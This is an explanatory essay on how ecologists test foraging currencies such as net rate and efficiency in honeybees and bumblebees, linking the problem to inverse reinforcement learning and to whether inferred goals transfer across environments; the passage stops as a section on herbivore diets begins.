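# What tests of animal foraging currencies show about recovering goals across environments

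## What a foraging currency is

In behavioral ecology, a foraging currency is the quantity that a model assumes an animal's feeding behavior maximizes, such as energy gained per minute or energy gained per unit of energy spent. Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, but researchers can't measure that by watching a starling feed for a morning. They use the currency as a proxy because they can calculate it from feeding times and energy values. Ecologists began building many such models in the late 1960s, and from the 1980s on they tested rival currencies by changing the conditions under which bees and birds fed.

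### Decision, currency and constraint

*Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990) divides these models into a decision, a currency and constraints, following the 1986 book of the same title by Stephens and John Krebs. The decision is whatever the animal controls, such as which prey it attacks. The currency is what its choices maximize. The constraints limit those choices or determine how much time or energy they take, and include how far the animal must fly, how fast it digests and what it can tell apart.

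The prey model, one of the two models ecologists have tested most, shows how the parts combine. A predator meets prey items one at a time. Each type of prey has an energy value, a handling time (the time it takes to catch and eat) and a rate at which the predator meets it while searching. The decision is the probability of attacking each type when the predator meets it, and the currency is the long-term average net rate of energy intake. Two of the constraints are that the predator cannot search while it handles prey and that it knows all the quantities in the model.

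Suppose that the better type of prey yields 10 joules (J) for 5 seconds of handling, and that the predator meets one for every 10 seconds of search. A predator that eats only this type gains 10 J every 15 seconds, or 0.67 J per second. A poorer type yields 3 J for 6 seconds of handling, or 0.5 J per second. Stopping for it would lower the predator's overall rate, so the model predicts that the predator ignores it, however common it is. If the better prey becomes scarcer, so that the predator meets one for every 20 seconds of search, eating only that type yields 10 J every 25 seconds, or 0.4 J per second. The model then predicts that the predator eats both types, even though the currency, energy gained per second, is the same.

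If an experimenter sets up the richer habitat and the bird still eats the poor prey, the currency may be wrong. But an assumed constraint may be wrong instead, for example, if the bird cannot tell the two types apart until it has one in its beak, has not yet learned how common the good prey is, or can swallow one item while looking for the next. The experimenter may also have misidentified the decision, if the bird controls where it looks rather than which prey it eats. The prediction follows only from the currency, constraints and decision together, so its failure doesn't show which of them is wrong, and the experimenter needs other evidence to find out.

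Stephens describes a failure of this sort. The prey model predicts that an animal always takes a given type of prey or always ignores it, and experiments have consistently contradicted this. But the model no longer predicts this once the modeler allows the animal's choices to vary at all, a mild change that still assumes the animal maximizes its rate.

Successful predictions can be just as hard to interpret. Animals stay longer in each food patch when patches are farther apart, and Stephens found this trend in nearly every case studied. He cites John McNamara's argument that any rate-maximizing model would predict it, and concedes that so would many other models in which getting more food in less time has some value. More precise predictions, which might have distinguished between these models, did badly. Stephens and Krebs found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits in 125 studies, although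 about 64% of those studies did not aim at a quantitative test.

### Rate and efficiency

Energy and time can go into a currency in several ways. For an option that yields energy *g*, costs energy *c* and takes time *t*:

- gross rate = *g* / *t*
- net rate = (*g* − *c*) / *t*
- efficiency = *g* / *c* in its gross form, or (*g* − *c*) / *c* in its net form

Over a long run of food items, the rate is the total energy divided by the total time. The option with the higher gross efficiency always has the higher net efficiency too, because net efficiency is gross efficiency minus 1. But the option with the highest gross rate may not have the highest net rate, and the best option by either rate may not be the most efficient.

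*Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory* (Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues, 1994) repeats an early example from the field. One option yields 2 J and uses 1 J, while the other yields 5 J and uses 3 J. If each takes 10 seconds, the currencies have the following values.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained | 2 J | 5 J |
| Energy spent | 1 J | 3 J |
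| Gross rate | 0.2 J/s | 0.5 J/s |
| Net rate | 0.1 J/s | 0.2 J/s |
| Gross efficiency | 2 | 1.67 |
| Net efficiency | 1 | 0.67 |

An animal that maximizes either rate takes B, and an animal that maximizes efficiency takes A. Early theorists rejected efficiency because B leaves the animal with 2 J and A with only 1 J, so they saw no reason for selection to favor A. Ydenberg and colleagues point out that this argument assumes that spending energy does the animal no harm in itself. By the time they wrote, efficiency had predicted the behavior of honeybees better than rate had, and it had also matched the flight speeds of longspurs and terns carrying food to their young.

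Changing the environment can help an experimenter tell currencies apart, as the same two options show. With both options at 10 seconds, a choice of A rules out both gross and net rate, while a choice of B rules out efficiency but leaves the two rates tied. If B takes 22 seconds instead, its gross rate of 0.23 J per second still beats A's, but its net rate of 0.09 falls just below A's 0.1. If an animal chose B when it took 10 seconds and A when B took 22, the first choice would rule out efficiency and the second would rule out gross rate, leaving only net rate of the three currencies. A discriminating environment for two candidate currencies is one in which they predict behavior that differs by more than the measurement error. This error matters in the 22-second version because the net rates differ by only 0.01 J per second, and a real bird might well treat the two options as equal.

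### Fitness, currency and decision rule

Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, call Darwinian fitness the ultimate currency of all decisions and treat a foraging currency as a surrogate that may guide behavior in the short term. They argue for net rate of energy gain as the surrogate because gaining more energy leaves more for reproduction, and spending less time feeding leaves more time for other activities, including avoiding predators. The argument holds if all else is equal, but if the fastest place to feed lies under a hawk's perch, feeding there can maximize net rate without maximizing fitness.

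The procedure an animal actually uses to choose is usually called a decision rule, and it is distinct from the currency. In the patch model, the other widely tested model, a forager feeds in a patch that yields less and less food. It gets the highest long-term rate by leaving when its current rate of gain has dropped to the average for the whole habitat. Stephens warns against reading this condition as the animal's own rule. A bird need not measure its rate of gain or know the average. In a given habitat, it could leave at about the right time by staying for a set number of seconds, or by leaving when it has gone too long without a catch.

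To claim that an animal maximizes a currency is to claim that it takes whichever available option scores highest in that currency. The claim implies nothing about what the animal intends or calculates. According to the University of Oxford's *New study shows how bumblebees make decisions 'on the fly'* (2023), bumblebees choose flowers in a way that maximizes the nectar sugar they collect each minute. The University of Cambridge's *Getting maximum calories in shortest time is the priority for bumblebees* adds that they do so even when it means using more energy. This finding would hold even if each bee followed a crude rule of thumb that happened to bring it near the maximum. It therefore leaves open whether a brain smaller than a sesame seed can make the complex decisions that Hamish Symington, who worked on the study, marvels at in the Cambridge article.

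*Quantitative ethology* (McFarland and Houston, 1981) also distinguishes between a cost function and a goal function. The cost function is a property of the environment and describes the actual risks to fitness that an animal in a given state runs there by doing a given thing. The goal function is what the animal's behavior optimizes, with whatever weights selection has given to food, effort and danger. The two should nearly match in a population that has lived under the same conditions for long enough. When an animal is moved into a laboratory, the real costs change at once, but the animal keeps its goal function. A starling in a cage may keep feeding as if a hawk could reach it. If it does, an ecologist who derived its currency from the true costs of life in the cage would predict its behavior wrongly, even with correct measurements.

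### Postulating a currency and fitting one

Ecologists usually reason forward. They argue from fitness to a currency, derive the behavior that would maximize it, and look to see whether animals behave that way. Bateson and Kacelnik contrast this with the descriptive models common in psychology and economics, where the observer starts from the choices and works back to a utility, a score that would make those choices the best ones. They give an example from the psychologist James Mazur, who found that pigeons choosing between delayed rewards behaved as if a reward were worth

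value = *A* / (1 + *KD*)

where *A* is the value of the food if it came at once, *D* is the delay in seconds, and *K* is a free parameter that differs from bird to bird and came out close to 1. The formula earned its place by fitting the pigeons' choices, without any argument that birds with such preferences would leave more young.

A utility worked out backward from behavior can include facts about the habitat where it was fitted. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about rates studies the same predator, which maximizes its net rate. The observer scores each prey item as its energy minus *k* joules per second of handling, and assumes the predator eats anything that scores above zero. In the rich habitat the predator eats the 10 J items, which take 5 seconds, and refuses the 3 J items, which take 6. Any *k* between 0.5 and 2 explains this. In the poor habitat the predator eats both, which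 requires a *k* below 0.5, so none of the earlier values work. They reflected how much energy the predator could gain per second in the rich habitat, which the observer mistook for a fixed dislike of handling. Long-term rate, which has no parameter to adjust, predicts the behavior in both habitats. A postulated currency can also be wrong, if the argument from fitness left out something that matters, but the first set of data can reveal the error.

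Computer scientists study the backward problem under the name of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) is the set of numbers that fixes how good it is to take action *a* in state *s*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual setting, a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the reward function, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The program looks for the way of acting that maximizes the expected value of

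*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + β *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + β² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behavior and a description of the environment. In the ecologists' terms, the choice of actions is the decision, the transition probabilities represent most of the constraints, and the reward function is the currency. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that the method is related to what economists call revealed preference, extended from single choices to long sequences of them.

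Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, partly because of a problem in modeling foraging bees. Researchers had already modeled bee foraging as reinforcement learning, but they assumed that the reward was a known, simple function of the nectar in each flower, levelling off as the nectar increases. Ng and Russell objected that a real animal's reward is unknown. A bee might weigh nectar against flight distance, time, and the risk from wind and predators, and it is hard to see how anyone could determine those weights in advance. They also showed that many different reward functions fit the same behavior. Shoichiro Yamaguchi, whose team at Kyoto University inferred what heat-sensitive worms find rewarding from how they move, makes much the same objection in Neuroscience News' *What Do Animals Want?*, saying that models that start from known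 rewards are no use for studying animals that behave freely.

Researchers infer goals because a record of behavior, though easier to get, covers only the conditions under which it was made. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that its history held little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore used car owners' behavior under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. This method assumes that the preferences stay the same when the tax changes. Ecologists are better placed to check such an assumption, since they can lengthen the flight, dilute the nectar or cool the cage, and then watch what the animal does.

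A goal inferred in one environment transfers if it predicts behavior in another without refitting. It is identifiable if the available observations rule out every other goal, except those that could never lead to different behavior. The foraging experiments provide evidence on when a currency inferred in one setting predicts what the animal does in the next, and on how far an experimenter can narrow down the currency by varying the setting.

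## Environments in which two currencies disagree

Honeybees often leave a feeder that never runs dry before they have filled the crop, the pouch in which they carry nectar. A bee that maximized her net rate of energy gain would seem to have no reason to do this, since the usual reason for leaving food early is that it is running out. Josué Núñez, who studied this behavior, proposed that bees hurry back to exchange information with other workers about where to feed. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, looked for an explanation based on energy alone. A bee burns more energy in flight when she carries more nectar, so each flower she empties increases the energy she uses on all her later flights. They calculated when she should go home if she maximized net rate or net efficiency, and compared both predictions with what bees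 did.

The comparison is informative only in a discriminating environment, where the two predicted numbers of flower visits differ by more than the measurement error. That error must include miscounted visits, variation in bees' behavior from trip to trip, and uncertainty in the predictions, which depend on estimates of how much energy flying uses.

### The cost of a heavier crop

The model follows a bee from the hive to a patch of flowers, through *N* visits, and back to the hive to unload. The one-way flight takes τ₀ seconds, each flight between flowers takes τ, each flower takes *h*, and the stay in the hive takes *T*₀. In flight an unloaded bee uses power *a*₀, and each flower's worth of nectar in her crop adds *b*. On a flower or in the hive she uses a much lower power, *p*, whatever her load. If each flower holds energy *e*, one trip comes to:

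- energy gained: *G* = *eN*
- energy spent in the patch: *a*₀(*N* − 1)τ + *b*τ*N*(*N* − 1)/2 + *phN*
- energy spent flying out and back: 2*a*₀τ₀ + *bN*τ₀
- energy spent in the hive: *pT*₀
- trip time: *T* = 2τ₀ + (*N* − 1)τ + *hN* + *T*₀

*C* is the sum of the three energy expenditures. Net rate is (*G* − *C*)/*T* and net efficiency is (*G* − *C*)/*C*. The *N*(*N* − 1)/2 term appears because the bee carries one flower's nectar on her first flight between flowers, two flowers' nectar on the next, and so on. Doubling the number of visits roughly quadruples this term.

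Schmid-Hempel and colleagues took the power figures from earlier work on bee metabolism: 0.0334 watts for *a*₀, about 0.0005 for *b*, and an eighth of *a*₀ for *p*. Their own bees averaged 22.8 seconds for the flight out, 12 seconds on a flower and 235 seconds in the hive, and each flower held about 10 J. With 20 seconds of flight between flowers, the equations give these results for a short trip and for a full crop, which takes about 55 visits:

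| | 19 visits | 55 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained | 190 J | 551 J |
| Energy spent | 17.4 J | 56.9 J |
| Trip time | 869 s | 2,021 s |
| Net rate | about 200 mW | 245 mW |
| Net efficiency | 9.93 | about 8.7 |

A bee achieves the highest efficiency with 19 visits and the highest rate of energy gain with 55. After 19 visits, her trip has brought in 10.93 J for each joule spent. The twentieth flower would bring 10 J for about 0.92 J of effort, a ratio of 10.89, so visiting it would slightly lower her efficiency. But it would also bring her a net 9.1 J in 32 seconds, or 284 mW, well above the 200 mW she has averaged. She should therefore go home if she maximizes efficiency and stay if she maximizes rate. Even the 55th flower, when her crop is heavy, adds energy at 273 mW, and she stops there only because her crop is full.

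Schmid-Hempel and colleagues found the best number of visits by computing the result for one number after another. For efficiency, calculus gives it directly:

*N*\* = √[2(2*a*₀τ₀ + *pT*₀ − *a*₀τ) / (*b*τ)]

The numerator is mostly the fixed energy needed to make a trip, which a bee can spread over more flowers by staying longer. The denominator is the rate at which her growing load increases the energy she uses in flight. If carrying nectar took no extra energy, *b* would be zero, and the efficient bee would fill her crop just as the rate maximizer does. The two currencies therefore disagree in this patch only because carrying nectar takes energy, and Moffatt (2000), in *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee*, later doubted that the weight carried determines how much energy foraging uses.

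### Twelve bees and twelve flight times

The patch stood 30 meters from the hive and had three artificial flowers, each with 1 microliter (µl) of 50% sugar solution. The experimenters refilled each flower after every visit. They controlled τ with sliding covers, so a bee that had emptied one flower had to stay in the air until another opened. Twelve marked bees took part, each with a different average flight time, from 3.9 to 49.9 seconds. Each made eight trips in a row, and the analysis used the last four.

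Flight time between flowers was a good thing to vary, because the two currencies respond to it so differently. With the bees' average parameters, the equations predict the following numbers of visits:

| Flight between flowers | Most efficient | Highest net rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 49 | 55 |
| 10 s | 29 | 55 |
| 20 s | 19 | 55 |
| 50 s | 8 | 47 |

At 4 seconds the two predictions are nearly the same, and bees vary enough that one that went home after 50 visits would fit either currency. By 10 seconds the predictions differ by 26 visits, and the gap stays wide from there on. The rate column hardly changes because, up to about 43 seconds, crop size limits the number of visits. A rate maximizer would carry more if she could. So efficiency predicts a steep fall in visits over a range where rate predicts no change. A slightly wrong metabolic rate is less likely to explain this difference in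 the shape of the response than a difference in a single number.

The bees made fewer visits as the flights lengthened. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues then used each bee's own flight, handling and hive times to predict her behaviour under each model, and compared the predictions with what she did. The rate model's predictions differed significantly from the observations (paired *t* = 8.54, *P* < 0.001), but the efficiency model's did not (*t* = 0.43).

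That second result is weaker than it looks. A paired *t*-test detects an average difference, and errors in opposite directions cancel. The regression line through the twelve bees was

observed visits = 0.66 × predicted visits + 8.30

so where efficiency predicted 8 visits the typical bee made about 14, and where it predicted 49 she made about 41. The bees adjusted in the right direction but by too little. Part of the reason may be that efficiency has a very flat peak. With 50-second flights, a bee that makes 14 visits instead of 8 loses only about 2% of her efficiency, and natural selection might have trouble correcting a mistake that small. She also raises her net rate by about 15%, which would matter if bees cared about both. But at short flight times they erred the other way, toward smaller loads, and that costs them rate as well.

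The design is also limited because each bee experienced only one flight time. The fall in visits is therefore a difference between bees, and the study did not test whether a single bee would make fewer visits as her flights grew longer.

Because the power figures came from other work, Schmid-Hempel and colleagues tried doubling and halving them. The efficiency model fitted better in both cases. According to the formula, at 20 seconds doubling *b* lowers the most efficient number of visits from 19 to about 14, and halving it raises the number to about 27. The rate maximizer fills her crop either way, so the two predictions remain different. At 4 seconds, halving *b* would make the most efficient load larger than the crop can hold, and both models would predict a full crop. The rate model's fit improved most when the team left time in the hive out of the trip, but the efficiency model still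 fitted significantly better (*P* = 0.01). They also reported that the analysis gave similar predictions for food up to 2 km from the hive.

In this experiment, the rate model as specified does poorly, and efficiency is the better of the two candidate currencies. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggested that maximizing efficiency is advantageous because flying wears workers out. Later papers tend to report the result without mentioning the comparison with the rate model. For example, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2025), on how adjacent honeybee colonies share out the landscape, cites this experiment for its example of an animal that maximizes net efficiency.

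### Four bumblebee studies that fitted both currencies

The view that bumblebees maximize net rate rested largely on field studies from around 1980. *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?* (Charlton and Houston, 2010) recalculates the predictions for efficiency, using the original numbers from four of these studies, all of which Stephens and Krebs had cited in their 1986 book as cases of rate maximizing. Efficiency fitted the results of all four studies as well as rate had.

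The studies failed to discriminate for different reasons, and some came closer than others.

Graham Pyke's 1979 study of how bumblebees move around a monkshood flower spike could not have shown whether the bees were maximizing their gross rate of energy gain, their net rate or their efficiency, however long he watched them. He compared several rules for choosing the next flower, such as always taking the closest one, and found that the bees' observed sequences did as well as the best rules. But the bees spent energy at the same rate under every rule, 0.010 in his units, so all three currencies ranked the rules in the same order.

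Hodges came closer to testing bees where the two currencies disagree. He calculated that a rate-maximizing bee should leave a larkspur plant if the first flower she tries holds less than 0.25 µl of nectar. Charlton and Houston put the threshold for an efficiency-maximizing bee at 0.19 µl. Hodges tested his prediction with flowers that held 0, 0.5 or 1.5 µl, and significantly more bees stayed on the plant at 0.5 µl or above than at zero. Both currencies predict this result, because none of the three volumes falls between the two thresholds. At 0.22 µl, a rate maximizer should leave and an efficiency maximizer should stay, but locating a threshold that precisely would require a great many bees.

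Best and Bierzychudek studied bees foraging on foxgloves, where nectar declines from the bottom of the stem to the top and a bee must decide how far up to go. A bee that maximizes net rate should leave after the fourth flower, and one that maximizes efficiency should leave after the fifth. The bees left after 4.55 flowers on average. Plausible changes in the parameters moved the rate prediction between 4 and 5 and the efficiency prediction between 4 and 6, so the first range lies entirely within the second.

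The remaining study, Pyke's of 1980, might have distinguished the two currencies in a different pair of patches. Pyke reasoned that bees able to move freely between monkshood and larkspur should do so until both yield the same net rate, and he found no significant difference in net rate in either of two years. Bees that maximize efficiency should equalize efficiency instead. Net rate and efficiency can both be equal across the patches only if the bees also spend energy at the same rate in each, or if they make no profit in either. The two currencies would therefore have predicted different behavior in patches where flight used energy at clearly different rates. In 1978 the efficiencies differed by 0.48 and the net rates by 0.17, but these figures are in different units, and Charlton and Houston did not have the variances they needed to test the difference in efficiency.

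It is tempting to count these as four successes for net rate anyway, since the predictions did come true. The trouble is that a successful prediction favors one hypothesis over another only as far as the other made it less probable. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under rate ÷ probability under efficiency)

If each prediction for the foxgloves has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one flower, an average of 4.55 is 0.95 times as probable under rate as under efficiency. Someone who started out thinking the two currencies equally likely should still think them about equally likely. By contrast, if a honeybee with 20-second flights goes home after 21 visits, her behavior is about 300 times more probable under efficiency than under rate, even with a standard deviation of ten visits. One such bee is therefore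 better evidence of which currency is right than all of the foxglove data.

The older studies still count against other ideas. If bees had stayed on a plant as often after an empty flower as after a full one, that would have been evidence against both currencies. Charlton and Houston also note that the original researchers were not trying to distinguish rate from efficiency, so their coarse scales were not a flaw given their aims.

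For future work they recommend changing the energy content of the food, because this generally shifts the predictions for net rate but not those for efficiency. The honeybee formula illustrates the efficiency result, since the energy per flower, *e*, does not appear in it. The predictions for net rate do not always shift, however, because sweeter nectar cannot make a rate maximizer stay longer if she would fill her crop anyway.

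### Later tests in bees

In the doctoral thesis *Optimal foraging behaviour of nectar gathering bumblebees*, Davis (1995) adapted the honeybee model to bumblebees and trained ten of them to fly back and forth between two artificial flowers in a glasshouse. When Davis cut the sugar from 75% to 50%, the number of visits changed by only 0.2 on average. The efficiency model predicted little change, but so did the rate model, which had the bees filling their crops at either concentration. This result therefore could not distinguish between the two currencies.

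The size of the loads was more informative, and it showed that an environment that separates two currencies can provide evidence against both. No bee filled her crop under any treatment, so the rate model failed as it had in honeybees. The efficiency model was closer but still significantly off, even after Davis measured the bees' energy use in the field instead of estimating it. Another treatment suggests a possible reason. When Davis halved the nectar in each flower, the six bees tested went from about 13 visits to 25, so they took home nearly the same volume as before. Under the honeybee formula, halving the load per flower raises the most efficient number of visits by a factor of only about 1.4, if nothing else changes. Davis suggested that the bees might be collecting a set volume.

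In *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023) tried a different way to distinguish the currencies. Their experiment was the basis for the Oxford and Cambridge announcements that bumblebees maximize the sugar they collect per minute. They offered bees a choice between horizontal flowers, on which a bee could land, and slippery vertical ones, at which she nearly always had to hover. The median visit lasted 14.3 seconds and used 0.13 J at horizontal flowers, compared with 21.2 seconds and 1.72 J at vertical ones. Hovering therefore reduces efficiency far more than it reduces rate.

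Thirty-six bees took part, twelve in each of three treatments. Each bee first made at least 60 drinking visits to flowers with a rough surface that she could grip, and then 90 to the slippery ones. The percentages in the last column come from the model that Pattrick and colleagues fitted to the choices:

| Sugar in vertical flowers | Sugar in horizontal flowers | Choices of vertical flowers at the 90th visit |
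|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 35% | 11.9% |
| 50% | 20% | 99.1% |

In the middle treatment, bees that normally prefer sweeter nectar gave it up for an easier landing. This does not show which currency they followed, because switching to the horizontal flowers raised both net rate and efficiency. The treatment in the last row tests the two currencies against each other. There, the bees would have been significantly more efficient on the horizontal flowers (*P* = 0.0013), but ten of the twelve kept hovering.

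This is good evidence against efficiency as the currency in these bees, but it is less direct evidence for net rate than the announcements suggest. In that treatment the two kinds of flower gave net rates that did not differ significantly (*P* = 0.15), so a rate maximizer had no strong reason to choose either. Pattrick and colleagues explain the bees' loyalty to the vertical flowers by an earlier finding that bumblebees stick with familiar flowers when the alternatives are equally rewarding. That is reasonable, but it means that predicting the choice requires knowing the bees' habits as well as their currency. They also caution that the conclusion relies on twelve bees in one type of experiment. Diluting the nectar in the horizontal flowers to a little below 20% would make the net rate higher for hovering. If landing were still more efficient at that concentration, the two currencies would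 predict opposite choices.

The crop-filling result in honeybees has had no equally direct retest that measured the bees' costs as they foraged. In a partial retest, *Honeybee economics*, Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016) let 22 honeybees drink inside a small chamber and calculated their energy use from the carbon dioxide they gave off. With unlimited syrup, the bees spent energy on keeping warm, which let them drink faster and raised their net rate. When the syrup came at only 15 µl per minute, warmth could not speed up their drinking, and they used less energy. Stabentheiner and Kovac could not confirm that a part-filled crop maximizes efficiency, because load size made no difference at the slow flow and bigger loads were more efficient with unlimited syrup.

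But their calculation covered only the bee's stay at the feeder, where she stands still and drinks. The 1985 prediction comes from the energy a bee uses to fly with a load, and without the flights in the equations, an efficient bee should fill her crop too. Crop filling in the chamber therefore could not distinguish between the two currencies. Stabentheiner and Kovac also mention a similar result from an experiment in which bees flew between artificial flowers. That result is harder to dismiss because the load should have mattered there.

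## Separating the currency from the assumed costs

The efficiency model predicts part-filled crops only if carrying nectar takes energy, so a researcher who assumes too low a value for that energy could wrongly reject the model. But a researcher who can choose any value could make the net-rate model predict part-filled crops too, by setting it high enough.

### Honeybees up to 2 km from the hive

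In 1982 Núñez reported how long honeybees stayed at an artificial food source when he varied its sugar flow and its distance from the hive, from 100 to 2,000 m. Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986), in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, used his results to test the model they had built for bees feeding 30 m away. They thought that optimality models too often fit one environment and predict nothing precise beyond it. They also admitted that they had worked out why efficiency might benefit bees only after seeing their first result, so success at more natural distances would strengthen their case.

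Núñez's bees carried home bigger loads when the sugar flowed faster and when the hive was farther away. They weren't simply loading more whenever food was good overall, since a faster flow raises a bee's overall rate of gain and a longer flight lowers it. But these trends don't separate the two currencies, because both currencies predict them once a model assumes that carrying nectar uses energy. The test therefore depended on the size of the loads.

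The model counts energy in micrograms (µg) of sugar. In the patch a bee takes in *Q* µg per second and burns *B* + *aL*, where *L* is the sugar in her crop. The load cost *a* is the extra sugar she burns each second for every microgram she carries. After *t* seconds her crop holds

*L*(*t*) = [(*Q* − *B*)/*a*] (1 − e^(−*at*))

She then flies home, and a heavier load makes her both burn more and fly more slowly, from 8 m per second when empty to 5 with a full crop of 36 milligrams (mg) of sugar. If *H* is the sugar she still has on arrival, and *C* is what she used on the flight out and in the hive, then:

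- net rate = (*H* − *C*) / total trip time
- efficiency = *Qt* / (*Qt* − *H* + *C*)

Kacelnik and colleagues knew less about *a* than about any other number in the model, and the predictions were sensitive to it. Take a bee that feeds 500 m from the hive, collects 20 µg of sugar per second and spends 235 seconds in the hive between trips, the average in the 1985 experiment. With the other figures from the 1986 model, the equations give these loads:

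| Load cost *a* (per second) | Most efficient load | Load with highest net rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ | full crop (36 mg) | full crop |
| 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 31 mg | full crop |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 18 mg | full crop |
| 75 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 mg | 18 mg |

If this bee goes home with 18 mg, she may be maximizing efficiency with a load cost of 3 × 10⁻⁵, or net rate with a load cost 25 times as high. An observer can't tell which from her load alone. Computer scientists later proved a related theorem, that an observer cannot separate an agent's goals from the way it plans by looking at behavior alone.

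Physiology can help separate the currency from the assumed costs. At the lower assumed cost, carrying a half-full crop takes about a third as much energy as flying empty. At the higher one, it takes more than six times as much, which isn't credible.

Kacelnik and colleagues applied this reasoning to all of Núñez's data. They tried a wide range of values for *a*, found those at which each currency matched the observed loads, and then asked whether a bee could have such costs. They called this a variant of "inverse optimality". They assumed a currency and worked back to the costs that would make it right, whereas researchers ordinarily take the costs as known and test whether the currency predicts the behavior.

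Kacelnik and colleagues set a ceiling for *a* using earlier measurements of flight, which suggested that a bee burns about 1% more energy for each milligram of nectar she carries. That comes to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per second for a bee that never lands. Núñez's bees visited 7 to 10 flowers a minute with about 2 seconds of flight between them, so they were in the air roughly 30% of the time, and a more likely value is 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ per second. Efficiency matched the bees' loads over a range of *a* below the ceiling, but net rate required values above it, so Kacelnik and colleagues rejected net rate and kept efficiency.

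The ceiling separates the currencies here, but the match between predicted and observed loads is weak evidence for either one, because Kacelnik and colleagues again judged it partly by the average difference. Raising *a* shrinks the predicted loads, so some value of *a* will usually bring the average error close to zero, whichever currency is right.

Efficiency did not pass a full test of transfer either, because Kacelnik and colleagues compared observed loads with those predicted using the best-fitting value of *a*. They also set the cost of unloaded flight about a quarter lower than in 1985, reasoning that the earlier bees had spent nearly all their flying time maneuvering between flowers. That correction is sensible, but it depended on the researchers' judgment.

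The pattern of loads across distances and flows is more informative, because a single value of *a* has to account for all of it. At intermediate flows, the efficiency model predicts that loads increase with distance until crops are full at a little over 1,000 m. This matches Núñez's earlier finding that loads increased between 100 and 1,000 m and then stayed the same up to 2,000 m.

The model predicts full crops at high flows at every distance, but when the source was 600 m away or nearer, the bees' loads grew with the flow and leveled off before their crops were full. Bees forage at around 600 m more often than at any other distance, so the model failed under ordinary conditions. A higher *a* would reduce the predicted loads at high flows, but it would also reduce them at intermediate flows, where the model did well. Net rate does no better, because with a plausible load cost it also predicts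 full crops at high flows.

Kacelnik and colleagues regarded the rejection of net rate as a clear step forward, but pointed out that failing to reject efficiency does not prove it right.

### What carrying nectar costs

Moffatt ran the experiment that Stabentheiner and Kovac mentioned, in which bees flew between artificial flowers, and measured the metabolic rate of free-flying honeybees at a set of automatic feeders. Each time the flow of sugar doubled, the bees' final load rose by 25% and their metabolic rate by 18%. Among bees carrying the same weight, those at the faster flow still had the higher metabolic rate, so heavier loads alone can't explain the increase. At slow flows, metabolic rate stayed constant during the visit even though the crop was filling.

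Moffatt reported in *Metabolic rate and thermal stability during honeybee foraging at different reward rates* that doubling the flow of food raised a bee's metabolic rate by about 4.4 milliwatts, while each extra degree of air temperature lowered it by about 3.1. Moffatt suggested that better food motivates a bee to work harder, and concluded that the efficiency hypothesis had lost support. The extra energy may go into heat, with bees keeping their flight muscles warmer when the food is better.

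This undercuts the 1986 explanation. If good food makes a bee burn more energy whatever her load, she uses the same extra amount every second, and leaving early doesn't reduce the energy she uses per milligram collected. Moffatt's figures imply that a foraging bee uses roughly 28 mW, nearly four times what the 1986 model assumes for an unloaded bee in the patch. Using that figure in the 500 m example, with *a* at its likelier value, raises the most efficient load only from 31 to 33 mg, whereas setting *a* to zero makes a full crop the most efficient load. The model's prediction is therefore much less sensitive to errors in how much energy a bee uses than to errors in how that amount changes with her load. The conflict is sharpest at slow flows, where bees leave with the emptiest crops and Moffatt saw no rise in energy use as the crops filled.

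Carrying nectar may still take extra energy, but only a little compared with keeping warm. Stabentheiner and Kovac cite measurements showing that flight takes more energy with a heavier load, and the metabolic rate of Moffatt's bees did rise during the visit at fast flows.

Stabentheiner and Kovac measured each bee's energy gain and energy use together, instead of borrowing energy-use figures from other experiments, and found that keeping warm can take a lot of energy. In their 2016 study, bees drinking unlimited syrup in the shade mostly used about 58 to 62 mW, more than twice what the 1986 model assumes for unloaded flight. The bees' efficiency at the feeder depended much more on air temperature and sunshine, for which the crop-filling equations have no terms, than on how much they drank. *Energetic Optimisation of Foraging Honeybees* (Stabentheiner and Kovac, 2014) had already reported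 an even wider range with richer syrup. During a stay that brought in about 465 J, a bee used 8 J in the shade at 15 °C and 0.57 J in the sun at 35 °C.

These measurements don't weaken the case against net rate, at least as an explanation of crop filling. If carrying nectar takes less energy than assumed, a bee maximizing net rate should be even more inclined to fill her crop, and the bees didn't fill theirs. But the claim that they leave early because it is efficient depends on loads raising energy use, an effect Moffatt could not find. Núñez's older idea that bees hurry home to exchange information is again a serious alternative, and Moffatt favors it.

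Some of the evidence for efficiency, such as the energy that bees saved at the slow flow in the 2016 study, doesn't depend on crop filling. Kacelnik and colleagues also point to Keith Waddington's 1985 work on the dance with which a forager recruits other bees to a food source. Both energy gained and energy spent affected the dance, but a joule spent had more effect than a joule gained, as it would if the dance reflected efficiency. For a bee that gains ten joules for each one she spends, saving a joule improves the ratio about ten times as much as gaining one. Net rate subtracts costs from gains, so it gives the two equal weight. Bees seem to give energy costs more weight than that, even if their part-filled crops have another explanation.

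### Herbivore diets and circular constraints

The honeybee researchers at least took their load cost from other bees. The problem is worse when a researcher estimates a constraint from the same behavior the model is supposed to predict. Critics raised this worry about Gary Belovsky's models of herbivore diets, which began with his 1978 study of moose.

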